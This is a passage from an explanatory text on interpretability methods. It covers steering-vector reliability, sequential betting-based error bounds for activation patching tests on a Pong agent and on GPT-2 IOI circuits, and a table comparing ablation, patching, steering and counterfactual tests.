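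*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) examined 40 datasets and found much more variation between examples in some than in others. The amount of variation in each dataset was moderately correlated between a Llama model and a Qwen model (0.47–0.49), so it depends partly on the data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) connects this pattern to how the steering direction is made, which is by averaging many differences between activations. Steering tends to work better on datasets where the individual activation differences point the same way, which researchers can check before they steer.

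The forum post recommends reporting the variance along with the average. In the invented case, the standard deviation is 9.2 for the first agent and 0 for the second. The post also warns against removing examples until the variance looks small, because someone who tries enough subsets will find a clean result by chance. Reporting the share of examples that moved the wrong way (30% and 0% here) is more direct.

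### Error bounds that allow early stopping

Besides hiding variation, an average from a small number of tests may be wrong by chance. Suppose someone claims that patching the ball feature sends the paddle to the predicted height for at least 90% of random pairs of frames, and the first 20 tests all pass. If the true share were exactly 90%, all 20 would pass 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). The chance of an unbroken run of passes drops below 5% at 29 tests.

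The calculation is valid only if the tester decides in advance to run 29 tests. In practice, people check results as they come in and stop when they like them. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 29 passes in a row even if the agent's true share is only 80%, after about 3,200 tests on average.

Asiaee's method allows the tester to check after every test. It treats testing as a series of bets against the possibility that the true share is only $m$. The tester starts with a capital of 1, and after $n$ tests it has become

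$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big)$$

where $Y_t$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $\lambda_t$ is the stake, which the tester chooses before seeing the result. With $m = 0.9$ and a constant stake of 0.5, each pass multiplies the capital by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the true share is 90%, the bet is fair, since

$$0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$$

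If the true share is lower, the tester loses money on average. In either case, the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the capital reaches 20 and state with 95% confidence that the share is above 90%.

| Results so far | Capital | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 passes | 1.63 | Continue |
| 20 passes | 2.65 | Continue |
| 20 passes, 1 failure | 1.46 | Continue |
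| 62 passes | 20.6 | Stop |
| 74 passes, 1 failure | 20.3 | Stop |

With no failures, this takes 62 tests instead of 29. A stake of 1/0.9 would bring the number back to 29, but a single failure would then reduce the capital to zero permanently. Asiaee's version adjusts the stake as results come in, up to a maximum of 0.5. In an experiment with no failures, it needed 64 tests to certify 90%, while a simpler method based only on the number of tests and the range of the scores needed 889.

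The method can also correct for testing many features and reporting only the best one. For 1,000 features, the tester can require a capital of 20,000 instead of 20, which takes 203 straight passes to reach at a stake of 0.5.

Testers can even concentrate on cases they expect to fail, if they reweight the results. Suppose the patch works 50% of the time when the ball is near a wall, which happens in 10% of frames, and 98% of the time elsewhere. The true average is 93.2%. If the tester draws 40% of the frames from near a wall, the raw average drops to 78.8%. Counting each of those frames as 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 of a test and every other frame as 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 tests restores 93.2%. In Asiaee's experiments, however, targeted sampling usually slowed certification of a high score. It did not clearly speed up ruling one out either. The better of two targeted versions took a median of 118 tests, compared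 with 88 for ordinary sampling.

All these guarantees require independent draws. Successive frames of one Pong game are nearly identical, so 62 of them provide much less evidence than 62 frames from separate games.

The bounds also apply to an average, so they do not reveal effects in the opposite direction. For patching in language models, Asiaee scores each patch by the share of the original logit difference it restores and counts negative values as zero, so a patch that pushes the answer the wrong way scores the same as one that does nothing. To check for this, a tester can score each test by whether the effect had the wrong sign and use the same method to put an upper limit on how often that happens.

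More precise scores also give no basis for choosing between explanations that all score well. Asiaee tested five circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, each with 3 to 13 attention heads. After 357 to 1,545 tests, the method certified that each circuit restores at least 95% of the logit difference on average. Asiaee therefore describes the method as a solution to estimation, not to identification. In the Pong example, it could establish that policies A and D both pass 99% of patching tests.

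### The four tests compared

In the table below, every entry applies only to the inputs and interventions that the experimenter sampled.

| Test | Claim it can support | Claim it can refute | What it leaves open | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The behaviour depends on the feature | The behaviour fails without the feature | What information the feature carries, and whether an unaffected network ignores the feature or has a backup | Removing an equally active feature, or a random change of the same size; a second replacement value |
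| Activation patching | The feature carries the information that differs between the two inputs, and later layers can act on it | This feature alone passes that information to the output | Whether other parts carry it too, and whether the patch worked by a normal route | A source input that differs in other ways but should give the same answer; patches to random features |
| Steering | Setting the feature to this strength is enough to produce the output | Setting the feature to this strength produces the output | Whether the feature has this effect at normal values, and whether the behaviour needs it | Other features and random directions with an equally strong push; strengths within the normal range |
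| Counterfactual state | The agent's actions depend on the property that changed | A rule that predicts a different action in the edited state | Which features inside the network produce the action, and what the agent does after other edits | An edit of similar size to something irrelevant; several versions of the same edit |
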